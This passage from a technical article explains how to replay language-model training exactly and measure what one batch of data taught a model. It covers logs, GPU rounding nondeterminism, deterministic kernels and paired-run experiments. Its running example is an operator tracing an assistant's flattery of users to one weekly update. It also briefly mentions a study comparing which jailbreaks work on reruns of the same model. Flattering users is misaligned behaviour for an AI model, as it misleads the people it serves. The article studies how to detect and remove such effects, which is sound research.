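
| Field | Bytes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Tag for the ordered identifiers | 8 | Links the record to the full list |
| Seed | 8 | Restores the random draws |
| Learning rate | 4 | Gives the value to apply |
| Update number | 4 | Places the microbatch in the run |
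| Number of examples | 2 | Checks the shape of the microbatch |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the end of an update |
| CRC32 checksum | 4 | Detects a damaged record |

The other part, the manifest, contains the full identifiers in order and takes up most of the log's space. Before a replay, the program checks that every record is intact and agrees with the manifest. It also compares both files with hashes saved earlier.

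To remove examples, the system copies the dataset without them. When the plan calls for a removed example, the program inserts its zero-weight dummy before looking anything up. The removed text therefore cannot enter the replay by accident.

The argument that this works is a proof by induction. Let $S_j$ be everything the program carries forward after microbatch $j$: the weights, the optimizer state and any gradient it has accumulated since the last update. The next state depends on the last one and on the logged inputs:

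$$S_j = F_E(S_{j-1},\, x_j,\, s_j,\, \eta_j,\, a_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the content of microbatch $j$, $s_j$ is its seed, $\eta_j$ is the learning rate, and $a_j$ indicates whether an update ends there. $F_E$ is one step of the program in a fixed environment $E$ of hardware and software. The proof compares the replay with a reference run that gives the removed examples zero weight. Both start from the same checkpoint, so their states are equal at the start. Suppose they are still equal after microbatch $j-1$. For microbatch $j$, both runs then use the same tokens for the remaining examples, the same dummies in place of the removed ones, and the same seed, learning rate and update boundary. If $F_E$ always gives the same output for the same input, the states are equal after microbatch $j$ and, by induction, at the end of the run.

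Abdullah X calls the proposition intentionally elementary. It is useful in practice because it narrows the cause of a failed replay to the starting state, one of the inputs, or the assumption that $F_E$ is deterministic. Experiments have to test whether a real program meets these conditions, and the system met them on three models.

| Model | Weights compared | Updates | Examples removed | Identity replay | Replay with removal |
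|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 162,322,944 | 1,266 | Four patterns, 20 to 1,013 of 20,256 | Identical | Identical in all four |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,775,208,960 | 1,266 | 1,013 of 20,256, at random | Identical | Identical |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1,498,482,688 | 625 | 400 of 4,000 | Identical | Identical |

The Llama model was trained five times on each example in TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors. In every case, both the weights and the optimizer state matched.

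The Llama test also shows why the procedure ends with a separate measurement. Removing the 400 examples changed the stored weights but hardly changed the model's scores on questions about them. The largest gap between the two distributions of scores was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learning rate was very low, and Abdullah X did not test the model before fine-tuning, so it may have learned few of these facts to begin with. A batch's measured effect can be close to zero even when the replay is exact and the measurement is correct.

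The evidence comes only from runs on a single GPU. Larger models train on many GPUs, which must also combine their gradients in a fixed order for the replay to be exact. The guarantee holds only on the same hardware and software, and only for runs that kept these records from the start.

Shared code is another weakness, because a mistake in it would affect both the replay and the reference run, and they would still match. They would also match if the checkpoint were saved too late, because both would start from weights that the suspect batch had already changed. A second implementation written by someone else would be a stronger test, as would a tiny model whose updates an engineer can compute by hand.

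### Why missing records are hard to replace

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, got unusually far in trying to rebuild a missing log from published code and data. They wanted to repeat the training run of a one-billion-weight model from DataDecide, a family of open models. Its developers had not released a settings file, so Chang and colleagues worked out the settings from the code. Their starting weights matched the original in all 99 arrays.

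They also rebuilt the data order and tested it indirectly, using the fact that a language model has a lower loss on text it saw recently. Smaller released models from the same family had a lower loss on the batches that the rebuilt order placed just before a checkpoint than on those that any other order placed there. This is good evidence that the rebuilt order was right.

The new models still differed from the original. Chang and colleagues gave all the models the same safety training and compared which jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, worked on each. The correlation was 0.84 between runs from the same seed, 0.81 between runs from different seeds, and 0.985 between models built on a single run. Two reruns on the same machines also differed from each other, so a settings file alone would not have made the replay exact.

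Some missing items can be recovered. If the code, the seed and the exact corpus survive, an engineer can usually regenerate the data order. If only a few library versions are possible, the engineer can try each one and see whether it reproduces the next checkpoint. This works only when the arithmetic is deterministic and there is a later state to compare against.

Other items can be lost for good. If a checkpoint contains the weights but not Adam's averages, the averages can be recovered only by replaying from an earlier, complete checkpoint. The weights before and after the next update reveal at most the ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$, and many pairs of averages have the same ratio but lead to different later updates. A GPU also leaves no record of the order in which it added up thousands of numbers.

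The operator with forty weekly updates and no such log therefore cannot replay the thirty-first exactly. It can start keeping complete records now so that later updates can be replayed. For the old update, it can train two new models under the same conditions, one with the suspect data and one without. The difference between them is evidence of the data's effect in a new run, not in the run that produced the model in service.

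### What hashes protect

The checksum in each 32-byte record detects accidental damage, such as a flipped bit on a disk. A strong hash of a whole file, such as SHA-256, shows whether the file has changed since it was hashed. Neither helps against someone who can replace both the file and its hash. To guard against that, the company must give the hash to an outsider before it has any reason to change the file.

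Even a hashed record can be false. Xia and colleagues studied a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to check the work. The company hands over hashes of its records before it learns which steps the client will replay, so it cannot edit the records afterwards, but it could have falsified them beforehand. In a test with a 7-billion-weight model, the researchers planted a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update in a 100-step run. A random check of ten steps accepted seven before reaching the false update size, which was recorded as zero but came out at about 0.085 in the replay. Separate replays of the other two affected steps, chosen deliberately, exposed the false loss and the skipped update.

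A hash also detects changes only to what goes into it. In a smaller test system, Xia and colleagues left one item at a time out of the hash. A company could swap in another base model unnoticed if the hash omitted the model's identity, and could train on undeclared data if it omitted the batches. Similarly, a hash of the dataset file does not detect a change to the tokenizer.

A matching hash shows that two states are equal, but a mismatch does not show whether they differ by one bit or completely. An engineer needs the saved states as well as their hashes to find the cause of a failed identity replay.

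### Open runs that others can replay

Publishing a model's data and code does not by itself make its training replayable. The most open class in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires the raw data, intermediate checkpoints and logs, but Hatta (2026) notes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that even this does not ensure that someone else will obtain identical weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a very full release of this kind, covers six models and includes 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, and the logs and code of the runs. Its 7-billion-weight model has 70 published checkpoints and trained on about 22 trillion tokens before its later stages, so the average gap between checkpoints is more than 300 billion tokens.

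Gensyn, a company that builds systems for distributed machine learning, designed a model specifically for replay. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 GPUs. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. They also released a program that lets anyone repeat a single step on one ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash.

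This required a data order that does not depend on the number of GPUs. In ordinary training programs, changing that number often changes the order of the batches. OPEN-1B has one numbered sequence of text windows, computed from the seed and the list of data files. With $R$ GPUs, GPU number $r$ reads every window $m$ for which $m \bmod R = r$, so changing the number of GPUs changes only which GPU reads each window. A checkpoint records how many documents the program has taken from each source, the state of the generator that chooses among sources, and the text left over from the last window.

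To repeat a step on one computer, the program works through the shares of all 48 GPUs in turn and adds up their gradients in the order the cluster used. Donaghy and colleagues removed some of the usual sources of randomness. The model has no dropout, and each random number depends only on the seed and its position, not on earlier draws. An automatic rule skipped ten steps after two unusually large gradients. Engineering problems interrupted the run, which went through seven segments, and after each restart the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. With this setup, training ran about five times slower than with an optimized standard program.

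The audit program uses the same arithmetic library as the original training, so it could miss an error in that library, much as shared code could hide an error in Abdullah X's system. The release is also better suited to identity replay than to removing data. Volunteers can divide an identity replay among themselves because each can start from a different published checkpoint. Removing a batch at step 40,000 makes every later checkpoint useless as a starting point, so somebody would have to run the remaining 41,000 or so steps in order.

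## Why the same program gives different bits on GPUs, and how that is prevented

The proof that exact replay works assumes that a training step always gives the same output for the same input. GPUs often break this assumption. They round the result of nearly every addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms, and that order can change between executions.

### Why the order of a sum matters

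A computer stores a fractional number with a fixed number of digits. FP16, a 16-bit format common in training, can store 65,504, but the next smaller number it can store is 65,472. It has to round everything in between. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *HAWKEYE*, give an example with three FP16 numbers, $a = 65504$, $b = -65504$ and $c = 1$:

$$(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1, \qquad a + (b + c) = 65504 - 65504 = 0$$

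In the second sum, $b + c$ should be $-65503$. FP16 cannot store that number and rounds it back to $-65504$, so the 1 disappears.

The error is usually far smaller. When Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues shuffled a list of a million random 64-bit numbers, the total changed by less than a trillionth (*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, 2024). But a training step contains an enormous number of sums, and a GPU splits most of them across many processing units that run at once.

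### What changes the order

Some causes can change the order from run to run, even on the same machine. Others change it only when part of the setup changes, such as the number of GPUs.

**Atomic additions** can happen in a different order on every run. An important case is attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on other tokens. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how the problem arises in FlashAttention, a widely used implementation. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, the program divides the text into blocks and gives them to different multiprocessors, the GPU's main processing units. Many blocks contribute to the same gradient, and by default each multiprocessor adds its contribution to the shared total as soon as it finishes. The additions are "atomic", which means that multiprocessors cannot overwrite each other's results, but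 their order is not fixed, so small variations in timing change the rounding. According to *DASH*, most other operations in a language model avoid this problem because they do each sum within one group of threads in a fixed order or contain no sums.

**Split reductions** affect matrix multiplication. Each number in the output is a sum of many products, and the program can cut a long sum into pieces, compute them in parallel and add the results. Where the cuts fall affects the rounding. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed matrix library, selects among its kernels (programs that run on the GPU) according to the size of the matrices. Changing the batch size can therefore change the order of the additions, which is another reason to keep the slots of removed examples filled.

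**Automatic kernel selection** can also differ between runs. An autotuner times many versions of a kernel on the machine and keeps the fastest. If two versions are almost equally fast, it may choose a different one in the next run. The versions compute the same mathematical function but don't always produce the same bits. A driver update can also change the bits, because the driver sometimes does the last stage of compilation when the program loads.

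**Communication between GPUs** adds another layer of sums, because each GPU computes gradients for its share of the batch and a communication library then adds the shares together. The result depends on the library's method and the number of shares. The data loader in PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) keeps the batches identical when the number of GPUs changes, as long as the data recipe stays the same, but it doesn't control how the GPUs add up their gradients. Some programs also divide a single matrix among several GPUs, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) identifies the number of parts as a major source of differences when models generate text.

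In a mixture-of-experts model, changing the number of machines can alter more than rounding. The model has many small sub-networks, or experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Training programs often limit how many tokens an expert may take, and drop the excess. Many programs apply this limit separately on each machine (Xin, 2026, *MoE Pretraining*), so dividing the same batch among more machines can change which tokens an expert drops.

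Chip generations have different numbers of processing units and cache sizes, so software divides the same multiplication differently on each. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and the models still differed. Badash and colleagues give an example in which the dot product of two four-number vectors is 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. They also found that the matrix circuits of these two generations have the same structure, so the software's division of the work may explain this difference.

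### How a last-bit difference grows

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, made the smallest possible change to a network, changing only the last bit of one weight in the first layer, and then trained it with everything else held fixed. By the end of training, the change in the loss was about 18 million times as large as the original change in the weight. Models trained this way differed from one another about as much as models trained with other sources of randomness. The source of a rounding difference therefore hardly matters, because training is unstable enough to amplify any change in a weight.

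Shanmugavelu and colleagues showed the same thing with ordinary GPU nondeterminism. They trained a small graph network, a model for linked data, 1,000 times to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects using the citations between them. Every run used the same inputs and seed, and the only nondeterministic operation was a sum over each paper's neighbors. After ten passes through the data, no two models had the same weights. Their losses were similar, so comparing losses would not have revealed the differences.

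For language models, the size of the effect depends on the architecture. Xin trained small models, most with about 25 million weights, on 20 million tokens. The runs used 32-bit numbers on CPUs. Xin then compared the models' predictions on the same held-out text using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. The table gives each result divided by the divergence that a new seed causes.

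| Change to the run | Mixture of experts | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Work divided differently among processes | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Last bit of one weight changed | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Different number of CPU threads | 0.79 | Not tested |

A dense model has no router and uses all its weights for every token. At 16-bit precision on a GPU, its difference rose to 0.58, while the mixture-of-experts model stayed at about 0.8. Model quality did not change. The mixture-of-experts runs that divided the work differently ended with losses about as close together as those of runs with different seeds, but their top predictions agreed on only 69% of tokens.

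In the mixture-of-experts model, the divergence grew quickly, from about 0.000000004 after eight steps to 0.02 after 64 and 0.28 at the end. The router drives the early part of this growth. If two experts have almost equal scores for a token, a rounding difference can switch the token from one to the other. The two experts then train on different tokens in each run, and the runs diverge further. At step 16, the gap between the competing scores was typically several hundred times smaller for the routing decisions that had switched than for the rest. Later, as the weights diverged, decisions with larger gaps also began to switch.

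The timing of the disturbance also matters. When Xin stopped a run and resumed it with the work divided differently, the final model changed substantially if the switch came after 10% of training, but barely changed if it came after 84%. An operator replaying only the last few updates may therefore see less noise than one replaying a whole run. Xin studied only training from scratch, and weekly fine-tuning may behave differently, especially if the learning rate starts high again each week.

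### Separating the removal from the noise

Suppose the operator of the flattering assistant removes the thirty-first update on a system that is not deterministic. The replayed model flatters less often than the original. Part of the difference may come from the removal and part from rounding:

$$f(\theta') - f(\theta) = \Delta + \varepsilon' - \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the final weights of the original and the replayed model, $f$ is the measured rate of flattery, $\Delta$ is the effect of the removal, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are the noise in the two runs. One comparison gives only the total, so to estimate the noise, the operator has to run the identity replay several times and see how much the results vary. These replays should start from the same checkpoint as the removal replay, so that the noise grows over the same number of steps.

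If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every run, the difference between the averages of $n$ identity replays and $n$ removal replays has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Suppose the flattery rate has a standard deviation of two percentage points across identity replays. Detecting an effect of one point at two standard errors then takes 32 replays of each kind. Each identity replay covers ten weekly updates and each removal replay covers nine, so the test takes 608 weekly training runs, compared with 19 if replays are bit-identical.

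Even then, the averages describe the effect of the removal over many possible patterns of rounding. The model in service was trained with only one of those patterns, which the operator cannot reproduce without determinism.

Testing the finished model's behavior can also add noise. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained their graph network deterministically but ran the finished model with the nondeterministic sum, about 12% of the output numbers still varied. The differences were only a few millionths, but in a language model a tiny difference can change which token comes next, and then all the text that follows. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to save memory during text generation and found that, at 16-bit precision, the way the GPU grouped the work affected the output about as much as the methods being compared. The operator should therefore test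 both models on the same machine, with the same batch sizes and deterministic kernels.

### Deterministic settings and their gaps

The simplest remedy is a setting in the training library, such as PyTorch's deterministic mode, which replaces nondeterministic operations with deterministic versions and stops with an error when no such version is available. Yang and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only within one release of PyTorch on one platform. The mode also cannot control kernels from outside PyTorch that use their own atomic additions.

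PyTorch's documentation is not fully reliable either. Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested the operations it lists as nondeterministic, with 10,000 runs on an H100 GPU, and only a handful varied. One of these, `scatter_reduce`, raised an error when they requested the deterministic result that the documentation had led them to expect. Running an identity replay is therefore safer than trusting the list.

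Determinism slows some operations much more than others. For a plain sum of about four million numbers, Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that adding in a fixed order took 0.2% longer on an older V100 GPU and up to 7.8% longer on a GH200. On an AMD chip, a deterministic method was the fastest. But the deterministic version of `index_add`, which adds rows of one array into chosen rows of another, took 161 microseconds instead of about 13. Training the graph network, which relies heavily on that operation, took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18.

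Making training on several GPUs deterministic requires changing several settings. For a system built on NVIDIA's Megatron library, vLLM's *Reproducibility* instructs the user to turn on Megatron's deterministic mode, forbid nondeterministic algorithms in a supporting library, give cuBLAS a fixed working memory, and make the communication library add gradients around a ring of GPUs. The user also has to uninstall FlashAttention-3. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's own training software, treats fixed seeds and bitwise determinism as separate goals, and describes only fixed seeds as adding little overhead.

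### Deterministic attention

Most of the slowdown from making training deterministic comes from attention. FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode in which the multiprocessors add their contributions in a fixed order, each waiting for the one before it. Qiang and colleagues found that this can reduce backward-pass throughput by up to 37.9%.

They traced much of the loss to the schedule. Language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so some blocks have much less work than others. Let $n$ be the number of multiprocessors, $m$ the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), $c$ the time to compute one block and $r$ the time to add its result. In their simplified model, the backward pass takes about

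$$T_{\text{FA3}} \approx m\big[n(c+r) + (n-1)r\big], \qquad T_{\text{best}} = \frac{m(n+1)(c+r)}{2}$$

The term $(n-1)r$ is the time that multiprocessors spend waiting for their turn, and FlashAttention-3 incurs this wait for every head. The new method, DASH, pairs long blocks with short ones and starts each multiprocessor at a different place, so that no two are ready to add to the same gradient at once. This removes the waiting while keeping the order fixed. The formulas suggest that DASH could more than double the speed, but the measured speedup on H800 GPUs was at most 1.28 times, which indicates that the formulas omit significant factors.

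*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) makes the sum independent of the order of addition. It rounds every contribution to a fixed grid before adding it, so the contributions can be added as whole numbers. Whole numbers, unlike rounded fractions, give the same sum in any order as long as the total fits in the memory set aside for it. With a grid of hundredths, 0.104, 0.237 and −0.318 would become 10, 24 and −32, which always add up to 2, or 0.02.

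The real grid is much finer. The program first computes a bound $B$ on the total size of the contributions $g_1, \dots, g_C$ to one gradient. It then sets

$$\alpha = 2^{\,b - \lceil \log_2 B \rceil}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \mathrm{round}(\alpha g_i)$$

where $b$ is 30 for the main gradient that causes the problem. The error is at most $CB/2^{b}$. Because the multiprocessors no longer wait for one another, the backward pass ran up to 1.84 times as fast as the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and its successor FlashAttention-4, and 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic kernel. Achanta measured this on one H100.

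FoldAttention also gives a sequence the same gradient bits whether the program processes it alone or packs it with others. In a removal replay, taking out one sequence therefore doesn't change the attention gradients of its neighbors through rounding. But the company has to use FoldAttention from the start, because a replay with it will be deterministic but won't match an original run that used atomic additions.

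### Determinism at production scale

Large developers already train this way. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry. One motive is debugging. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues find faults in production training by checking whether runs match bit for bit, because the loss and similar summary figures are too noisy to show where two runs first differ.

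The largest example is DeepSeek-V4, a family of two mixture-of-experts models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports training the models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, and building deterministic kernels to make training and text generation reproducible bit for bit. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the company replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library and avoided split sums wherever it could. In the backward pass, each multiprocessor writes to a separate buffer, and the program adds the buffers in a fixed order. The kernels are also batch-invariant, meaning that the result for one example does not depend on what else is in the batch. DeepSeek reported that its matrix multiplication matched or beat the standard split method in most major cases, but this comparison does not cover the whole training step.

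NVIDIA's Megatron Core, which many companies use for training on large clusters, also supports bitwise-deterministic pretraining, as Aithal and colleagues described in October 2026. Xin notes that the guarantee holds only if, among other things, the division of work among the GPUs stays the same. A company that trained on 512 GPUs and later has only 256 free therefore cannot count on an exact replay.

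These systems show that deterministic training is practical at the largest scale. The evidence for exact removal is much narrower, since Abdullah X's removal replays ran on a single GPU. There is no obvious reason for removal to fail on a deterministic cluster, because the replay uses the same kernels on slightly different data. However, the replay would have to repeat every later step on the same number of GPUs, and those steps would still take compute even with DeepSeek's kernels.

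### Replaying on a different chip

A company may no longer have the chips that trained its model. Several methods aim to give the same bits on different hardware.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepOps, a library that performs every addition in the same order on any supported GPU. Large matrix multiplications took less than 30% longer than with PyTorch, and training a Llama model with about a billion weights on an A100 took around 60% longer. Donaghy and colleagues measured a fivefold slowdown for OPEN-1B on six machines joined by a slow network. The gap was wider on fewer machines, because the network delayed the standard program more than the reproducible one. A faster network might therefore increase the relative slowdown. The GPUs reached only about 5% of their peak arithmetic speed during the run.

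In Verde, once the two sides know which step differs, they also compare hashes within it to find the first operation that differs. A referee then has to repeat only that operation. An engineer could use the same search to find out why an identity replay failed.

Srivastava and colleagues instead let the chips add in different orders. The original run computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each operation. Since two chips usually disagree only in the last few of the 64 bits, rounding removes most of the differences. Rounding fails when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one chip may round up and the other down. For results near a halfway point, the original run records which way it rounded, and the replay rounds the same way. With this method, they exactly reproduced the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and GPT-2, a language model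 with 117 million weights, across three types of GPU.

Rounding logs work much better for identity replays than for replays that remove data. Once the suspect batch is removed, the later steps produce new numbers, and the recorded rounding decisions no longer apply. The replay can still round to 32 bits, but a few results near a rounding boundary may round differently than they would have on the original chip, and those differences can grow. RepOps does not have this problem because it fixes the order of operations for any data.

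Badash and colleagues built Hawkeye, which reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplication on a CPU without adding work to the original run. To do this, they had to discover how NVIDIA's matrix circuits add and round. To test whether a circuit adds a certain group of products together first, they filled the group with large numbers that cancel to zero and put tiny numbers everywhere else. If the result was the same as with zeros in the group, the large numbers had cancelled before rounding could erase the tiny ones. Based on these tests, Hawkeye reproduced multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in every trial, on three chip generations.

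The order also depends on how the software divides a large matrix. Yang and colleagues worked out how cuBLAS does this and wrote open kernels that gave the same bits on three recent NVIDIA chips, except in one case where they found a bug in cuBLAS. The two results could let an auditor recheck single operations from an old run long after the original chips are no longer available. Replaying months of training on CPUs would be far too slow, so an operator who wants to be able to replay that much training should keep some of the original GPUs, with their drivers and libraries unchanged, for as long as the logged updates may need testing.

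## What paired runs have measured, and how far one run generalizes

With deterministic training, researchers can build pairs of models that are identical in every bit until one trains on a different piece of text. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) did this for a small language model trained from scratch. Banaei and colleagues did something similar for a published model with a billion weights. Their measurements give a direct idea of how much one piece of text changes a language model, how long the change lasts, and what an investigator can mistake for that change.

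### One row of text in a GPT-2 run

Speck and Shepard trained 32 copies of GPT-2, an old and small language model with 124 million weights, on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. They trained four models with each of eight seeds. They confirmed with hashes of the weights that the four models with the same seed were bit-identical through step 199 of 9,536. At step 200, when the learning rate peaked, three of the four models received a new row of text in place of one of the 256 rows in the batch. The fourth model, the twin, kept the original row.

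The new row had 1,024 tokens, and 830 of them were the same for all three models. The other 194 held one of three passages. The first described Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour in 1964 and whose full name occurs four times in the training data. The second described an invented Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington. The third was a string of random characters. Speck and Shepard matched the two prose passages so that each changed the batch's gradient by almost the same amount, about 2.2% of the gradient's length.

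To find out whether a model had learned its passage, the researchers compared that model with the one that had seen the other prose passage. Both models' training data had the same original row removed and the same surrounding text added, so they differed only in the passage. The table gives the advantage of the model that had seen the passage, in nats, the natural unit of log-probability. An advantage of 0.04 nats means this model gives a typical token of the passage about 4% more probability than the other model does.

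| Passage | Advantage after 50 steps | Advantage at the end | Smallest effect they could reliably detect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Real drummer | 0.044 | −0.009 | 0.079 |

After fifty steps, the advantage appeared with all eight seeds for both passages. By the end of training, neither advantage was distinguishable from zero. For the pianist, an effect of the original size would probably still have been detectable, so the effect probably shrank. The evidence that the drummer's effect shrank is weaker, because the experiment could easily have missed the original effect of 0.044 nats even if it had persisted.

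The weights showed the opposite pattern. Fifty steps after the change, the models that had seen the pianist passage were an average distance of only 1.4 from their twins. That distance grew to 8.7 after a hundred steps, 220 by the middle of training and 237 at the end. Across all 24 altered models, one row of text, seen once, produced an average final distance that was 44.1% of the distance between models with different seeds, and 92% of it was already there by the midpoint.

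Most of this movement had little effect on what the models did. Speck and Shepard took pairs of finished models, blended their weights in different proportions and measured the loss of each blend on held-out text. A blend of two models with unrelated weights usually works much worse than either model. For models with different seeds, the loss of the blends rose as much as 4.93 above a straight line between the two models' own losses. For an altered model and its twin, it rose by only 0.148, or 3.0% as much.

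The distance also contained no information about the text, since random characters moved the weights as far as the prose did, to within 2% at every checkpoint. Changing the last bit of one weight can also change the course of training, so the distance probably reflects the instability of training more than anything the model learned from the passage. A large distance between a replayed model and the original therefore provides almost no information about the suspect data.

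An engineer also can't save time by replaying only the first few steps after the removal. The difference in training loss between an altered model and its twin fell to about 0.00007 ten steps after the change, then rose to about 0.01 around step 300, and was still about 0.0015 at the end.

### A drift that has nothing to do with the passage

Simply comparing each altered model with its twin would have led Speck and Shepard to the opposite conclusion. The largest such difference at the end of training was for a model tested on the passage it had *not* seen. It differed from its twin by 0.052 nats, in the same direction with all eight seeds. They attribute this to a drift that the altered models shared, but did not isolate its cause. The altered models had in common the loss of the original row and the 830 tokens of surrounding text, either of which could have caused the drift.

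With exact replay, the operator of the flattering assistant would make the same simple comparison, between a model that trained on the suspect batch and one that did not. The difference between them includes what the first model learned from the suspect text and any other effects of having a different batch at that step. Removing a harmless batch might produce some of the same difference.

The experiment has several limits. Before training any of the models, Speck and Shepard fixed their main test, which was whether the real and the invented subject led to different losses when they blended each altered model with its twin. They found no difference. They later added the test of whether the models had learned the passages. They also used only one model size, one pair of prose passages and one point in training. The effect of a row seen once could easily fade over the more than 9,000 steps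 that followed. By contrast, a weekly update contains thousands of conversations that may all push the assistant in the same direction, and it may be only a few weeks old.

### Thousands of documents in OLMo 2

Banaei and colleagues tested far more text in their rerun of OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, a late stage of 23,852 updates during which the learning rate falls to zero. The twin was the original model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before training, they sorted documents into 7,814 pairs that came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict. They inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The inserted documents replaced 0.135% of the stage's tokens.

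Let $L(d)$ be the average log-probability per token that a model gives to document $d$. Banaei and colleagues define the document's gain as the difference between the new model and the twin, and estimate the effect of training on a document by comparing gains within each pair:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{new}}(d) - L_{\text{twin}}(d), \qquad \hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tau(d_i^{\text{in}}) - \tau(d_i^{\text{out}})\big]$$

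Here $d_i^{\text{in}}$ is the inserted document of pair $i$ and $d_i^{\text{out}}$ is its held-out partner. The main result, 0.0221 nats per token, comes from the 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and Banaei and colleagues inserted $d_i^{\text{in}}$ only once. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of these pairs.

The effect varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than the average. A single document's gain is therefore poor evidence that the model trained on it. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents, Banaei and colleagues detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones, but thirteen pairs together were enough to detect the effect four times out of five. For scientific papers, the effect also rose almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 with one copy to 0.0802 with four and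 0.7258 with thirty-two. A suspect batch that makes the same point in many conversations should therefore be easier to test than a single odd example.

### How the effect fades

Banaei and colleagues also scored the documents on the checkpoints that both runs had saved every 1,000 updates. At the last checkpoint before a document's insertion, the difference within pairs was almost zero, as expected. It jumped at the next checkpoint and then declined.

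| When they inserted the document | Effect at the next checkpoint | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% |

The early documents had a larger effect at first because the learning rate was still high, but that effect also had more time to fade during later training. These differences nearly cancel, so documents from the beginning and end of the stage had about the same effect on the finished model. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude that effects don't fade. The cancellation depends on this particular learning rate schedule. The effects also fade somewhat more than the table suggests, because the first measurement came an average of 495 updates after the insertion.

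These results are compatible with the GPT-2 experiment, where the "undetectable" effect could still have left a small lasting trace. If the pianist passage had kept 21% of its early effect, about 0.008 nats would have remained. Speck and Shepard measured 0.010 nats at the end of training, and with eight seeds they had little chance of telling an effect of that size from zero.

The fading is a reason for the operator to compare the two models at more than one point. The original run has a checkpoint after each weekly update, and the replay produces matching ones. For example, if the suspect data came in the thirty-first of forty updates, there are nine later pairs of checkpoints to compare. Comparing them all requires no extra training, and it could show that the update made the assistant much more flattering in the first weeks and that later data then weakened the effect, or that the effect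 grew.

Later training left the average effect mostly intact but changed which documents showed it. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the training that turns OLMo 2 into an assistant. Afterward, 89% of the average effect remained, but the effects in individual pairs had a correlation of only 0.32 with those measured before this training.

### Documents that nobody inserted

The held-out documents became more probable too. Held-out scientific papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that insertion itself added for papers. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066. Papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens, so training on some papers seems likely to have made other papers more probable. Without the held-out partners, Banaei and colleagues would have reported an effect about twice as large as the real one.

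Banaei and colleagues could not rule out that some of the gain came instead from the change of machines. The Allen Institute used 256 GPUs, while they used 16, with different programs for attention and the loss. However, they point out that the largest shift was on the kind of document they had inserted most.

The Allen Institute had also run the stage on 64 GPUs with a different seed, which put the same data in another order. On documents that neither of the institute's two models had seen, the models differed by only 0.0001 nats per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. So neither the data order nor the number of GPUs seems able to explain an average shift of 0.0243. The different attention and loss programs remain possible explanations.

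Banaei and colleagues then used the third model as the reference in place of the twin. The estimated effect was again 0.0221, and they would have needed fourteen pairs instead of thirteen to detect it. The new reference kept 92% of the twin's advantage over guessing in telling inserted documents from held-out ones. For an average over thousands of documents, an ordinary retrained model therefore served almost as well as one with the same data order. This helps someone who has lost the log and wants to study a large collection, but it is less help to an operator who has one suspect batch and one model to explain.

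### The objection that one replay is one draw

Exact replay keeps all the random choices of the original run, so its result belongs to those choices. With another seed, removing the same batch might have had no effect, or the opposite one. In the notation used earlier, where $\xi$ stands for the random choices, the effect in one run and its average over runs are

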